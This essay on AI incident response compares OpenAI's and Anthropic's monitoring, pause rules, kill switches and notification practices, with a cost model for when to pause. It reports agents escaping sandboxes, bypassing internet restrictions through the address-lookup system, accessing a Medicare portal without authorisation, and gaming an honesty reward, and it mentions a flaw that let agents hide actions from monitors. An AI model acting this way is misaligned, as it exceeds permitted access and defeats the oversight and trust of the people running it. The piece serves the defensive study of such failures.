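On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a plan for deciding in advance which signs of trouble are serious, who must be told and who may stop a run. Part of it was already in force. According to OpenAI, software monitors its agents' written reasoning and alerts security and research staff to worrying behaviour. The goal is to alert them within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

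The new rule requires the people who want to continue a run to make the case for it, whereas in June the run apparently continued because nobody had made a strong enough case for stopping it.

The rest of OpenAI's plan was not yet in place. The company said it would define severity levels and the response to each, name the teams that must take part, and clarify who has the authority to pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. It was also still building a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody answered a page.

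Anthropic relies more on automation. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a classifier, a program that judges an agent's actions as they happen. If an agent aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic does not give its staff a deadline like OpenAI's, but it needs one less because the task has already ended by the time anyone looks.

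Anthropic built a similar classifier for training, changed so that models would not learn to evade it. It paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks to make time for this work. It also asked outside testers to check before every evaluation that the test machines are sealed off, and to run a monitor that ends the evaluation if the model goes beyond its permitted targets.

A developer can also roll back training. In February, Anthropic's staff noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. They discarded three days of training, went back to a copy saved before the model had picked up these habits, and changed the tasks that had led to them. This is a generic mitigation, and it loses little training if staff notice the problem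 early and have kept the older copy.

Both companies still depend on people to recognise a false alarm. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed training environments, which then stayed in use too long. OpenAI's rule could fail in the same way, since the easiest way for staff to avoid a pause is to declare the alert false just before the deadline. Someone who was not on call should therefore re-examine a sample of the dismissed alerts.

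### When does a pause pay?

Whether 30 minutes is a sensible limit depends on how fast the harm builds up and what a pause costs. Suppose that an alert has a probability *p* of being real, that a real fault does *H* dollars of harm per hour, and that staff need *T* hours to investigate. Leaving the system running in the meantime has an expected cost of *pHT*. A pause costs a fixed amount *F* for stopping and restarting, plus *c* for each idle hour. Pausing is cheaper if

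*pHT* > *F* + *cT*.

In an invented example, an alert during a research run has a 10% chance of being real. A real problem would do $1 million of harm per hour, while pausing the run would cost $40,000 for the restart and $20,000 per hour for idle computers. If the investigation takes half an hour, leaving the run going and pausing it both cost $50,000 on average. If it takes two and a half hours, leaving the run going costs $250,000 on average and pausing it costs $90,000.

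Staff seldom know at the start how long an investigation will take. A time limit lets them dismiss the easy false alarms first, and an alert still unresolved when time runs out is more likely to be real. Suppose that 10 out of 100 alerts are real and that staff can dismiss 70 of the 90 false ones within half an hour. Of the 30 alerts left, a third are real. With the other figures unchanged, a pause is then worthwhile if the rest of the investigation will take more than about eight minutes.

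The table shows how the break-even point changes. Pausing is worthwhile if staff expect the investigation to take longer than the time in the last column.

| Invented case | Chance the alert is real | Harm per hour if real | Cost of each paused hour | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research run | 10% | $1 million | $20,000 | 30 minutes |
| Research run, weak alert | 2% | $1 million | $20,000 | Never |
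| Research run, faster agent | 10% | $5 million | $20,000 | 5 minutes |
| Model that hospitals use | 10% | $1 million | $300,000 | Never |
| The same model, with a backup | 10% | $1 million | $30,000 | 34 minutes |
| The same model without a backup, fault endangers patients | 10% | $10 million | $300,000 | 3 minutes |

For the hospitals, leaving the model on is instead the better choice, because a pause would delay care. As long as the expected harm is $100,000 per hour and a pause costs $300,000 per hour, the case for leaving the model on gets stronger the longer the investigation takes. A pause would make sense if the chance of a real fault rose above roughly 30%.

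The answer reverses again if there is a backup. This might be an earlier version of the model that the developer has checked for the same fault, or a routine that hospital staff have practised for working without the model. Either has to be ready before the alert. The last row shows that dependence on a model can increase the harm from a fault as well as from an outage, and a fault that gives doctors wrong doses could do far more harm than an outage.

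Deciding to stop can also be easier when less has to be stopped. Ending one agent's task might waste $100 of computing. If there is even a 1% chance of a real fault, and the fault would do $1 million of harm per hour, waiting one minute costs about $167 on average. This supports Anthropic's choice to let software end individual tasks immediately. OpenAI similarly concluded after the Hugging Face break-in that safeguards have to work at the speed of the agents, and 30 minutes is too slow for that.

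In the formula, harm builds up at a steady rate, but an agent that steals a password may do most of the damage in a second. Money is also a crude measure of harm to patients. A company can estimate *p* only if it keeps count of how many past alerts were real.

### The September incident

OpenAI had a real incident 25 days after it published its arrangements. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post. It was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the agent found that the system for looking up internet addresses could still reach the internet, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. After a test question about the capital of France got through, the agent sent 18 more.

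Monitoring caught the agent about 15 minutes after it reached the outside service, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report. This was much faster than in July, when agents had been reaching the internet for 11 days before the alert that led to their discovery.

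Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and staff were then confused about whether the run should have stopped. Somebody halted it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer had acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied, staff should have paused the run about two hours earlier.

The rule may not have applied, because it covers only alerts severe enough to page staff, and it is unclear from OpenAI's account, as reported, whether this alert was. OpenAI found that its monitoring had rated the severity of some similar cases too low. In others, whoever assessed the alert saw that the agent had not got the information it was seeking and concluded from this that it had not reached the outside, although its requests had gone through.

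The incident did little apparent harm, but it showed that an automatic stop can slow people down if they expect it to act and have no instructions for when it doesn't. The page for this alert should include instructions for the reviewer to confirm that the run has stopped and, if it is still going after a minute or two, to stop it by hand.

OpenAI was much more careful about restarting than in July, when it resumed its tests a day after the repair. It abandoned the model involved and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The upgrades made after July had proved insufficient, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. The company then set teams of AI agents to attack its research environment. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously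 unknown flaws, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on 1 October, after repairs and improvements to the monitoring and shutdown systems.

This was a better way to approve a restart, because OpenAI looked for other flaws as well as fixing the known one. But OpenAI judged the result itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a separate review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

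### A faster switch and the people who use it

In November, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* says a model's output should halt within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. Each job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job still has permission to continue. Withdrawing permission stops the job, so the system does not rely on the researchers' own programs, which differ from job to job and often change.

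Control Room refuses all requests if it breaks down (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). This suits research, where the safe state is usually "off". It would be a bad design for the model in the hospital example, because a fault in the switch would cut off every hospital. OpenAI has separate systems for taking down the models its customers use.

Control Room doesn't shorten the time staff take to decide. If they take their full 30 minutes, the 35-second switch adds about 2% to the total. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many false alerts have led to a stop. A research program may also keep running after it loses access to the model.

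Human decision-making is now the slow part of the response. OpenAI says that recognising this kind of behaviour can require specialists in alignment, safety, security and the later stages of training. By the earlier staffing calculation, keeping one person from each of these four fields on call at all times would take about 20 people. But a developer could let any one trained person stop a run within minutes, and call the specialists to find out what happened and advise on restarting.

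Restarting should be harder than stopping. A needless stop wastes some computing time, but a premature restart can repeat the incident, as it did in July. One named person should approve each restart, after hearing from everyone who has seen the agents misbehave. OpenAI's plan includes clarifying who can approve restoration, but does not specify who that will be.

A developer can borrow staff from other teams for work that takes months. In a company-wide effort that began in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It set criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old work. Such criteria stop managers from quietly taking their engineers back when a product deadline approaches. The effort mostly missed evaluations run by outside partners, where the incidents disclosed in July occurred.

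### Late notice to Australia

Responding to an incident also includes telling the people it affects. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened public and private files. Mediafax reports that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September. The Australian authorities say the agent did not see anyone's personal data.

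OpenAI took 54 days to find the incident and another 30 to report it. The first delay was a failure of monitoring, but the second is harder to excuse because the company already knew about the incident. It published its plan halfway through those 30 days and promised to clarify who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate", but set no deadline for the notices.

OpenAI may have needed some of that time to work out what the agent had done. It was also searching a huge record of past activity, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Still, within days of finding the records, Anthropic began contacting the organisations its models had broken into. A developer can keep a first notice short and say in it that the facts are uncertain. The portal's operators could have used the extra weeks to check their own logs and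 close the gap.

The coordinator should be responsible for giving notice of old incidents. The technical staff who find one have no emergency to handle and plenty of other records to read, so a notice can easily wait until somebody decides that it is their responsibility. A written limit of, say, three days from discovery would leave less room for delay.

On 16 September, OpenAI began a voluntary scheme for publishing cases in which its models misbehave. It released six reports covering the previous six months alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that the company was introducing a new process for staff to report safety issues internally. This process could help with the problem in May and June, when different teams seem to have known different parts of what was happening.

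### What the law requires

New laws set deadlines for reporting incidents but hardly any for responding to them. California's SB 53 requires AI developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to make a first report within two days of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days of a death, and 15 days of other serious harm.

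All of these deadlines are shorter than the 30 days OpenAI took to tell Australia. But the rules are aimed at severe harm, and access that exposed no personal data might not count. And the reports go to regulators, so a developer could meet the deadline without telling the organisation whose system its agent had entered.

The duty to be able to respond is much looser. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to the Californian law and also cited the European code. The framework's section on incidents covers detection, investigation, mitigation and external reporting. However, the law does not specify how quickly a developer must be able to stop a model, and it does not require someone to be on call or staff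 to practise, so a company could comply by publishing and following a slow plan.

### Shared playbooks and exercises

Researchers have been proposing response plans for AI incidents for several years. *Deployment Corrections*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in 2023, describes a toolkit for dealing with models that turn out to be dangerous after release and borrows from incident response in cybersecurity.

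*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), a research agenda, calls for playbooks that the whole industry could share. It reports the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. They ranked response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, but not among the ten most important priorities.

Gekker and colleagues call for a separate playbook for each role. A model's developer might have to restrict what its agents can do, cut off access or return to an earlier version. A hospital that uses the model might have to disable one application and call the developer. The victim of an attack by an AI agent needs help detecting it and finding out who is responsible. Gekker and colleagues also want staff to practise responding to invented incidents, such as a stolen model or sabotaged training data, to expose gaps and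 establish who may make disruptive decisions.

Some of the people behind the agenda have a financial interest in it. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and built the misconfigured tests in Anthropic's incidents. They disclose this, and independent reviewers at RAND, a research organisation, checked whether such interests had influenced the recommendations.

The main objection to playbooks is that people write them from past incidents, and the next one may be different. Anthropic warns that future incidents may involve other behaviours and causes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had not captured, which appeared only when its staff began using a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and then restored limited use. The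 September incident also fits the objection. A playbook based on the July incident would have told responders to check the service that supplies software packages, but the agent in September got out through the address system.

The objection is strong against pages that name a cause, but much weaker against pages that name an action. In both July and September, the right first step was to stop the run, and responders could have done that without knowing how the agents had got out. Responders can also find every running copy of a model, save the records and tell the people affected before they know the cause. A shared playbook should therefore start from signs, as symptom-based reactor procedures do. One such sign is an agent contacting a system it was told to leave alone. The diagnosis should come after the run has been stopped.

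Very little of this has been properly tested. OpenAI's attacks on its own environment tested the monitoring and the barriers around the agents, but not how quickly people decide. The September incident accidentally tested the paging and stopping arrangements, and the stopping arrangements failed. Gekker and colleagues say that playbooks need empirical studies and exercises before wide adoption, so theirs remain proposals. Outsiders may learn more from the agreements OpenAI signed in November with four independent assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI's monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its safeguards, and such monitoring triggers the 30-minute rule. But thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive pledged. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell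 it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This could make it hard to explain a decision like the one in June, when the reasons were mostly not written down.

Developers could test how their staff respond with unannounced drills. A few staff would make a harmless program behave like an escaping agent, then record how long the people on call took to stop it and whether they told the right teams. Half of the drills should use an escape route that no playbook covers, and in some the automatic stop should fail. Using the invented figures for the research run, a drill that paused a real run for an hour would cost about $60,000, which is modest if it reveals, before a real escape, that nobody knows who is supposed to stop the agent.
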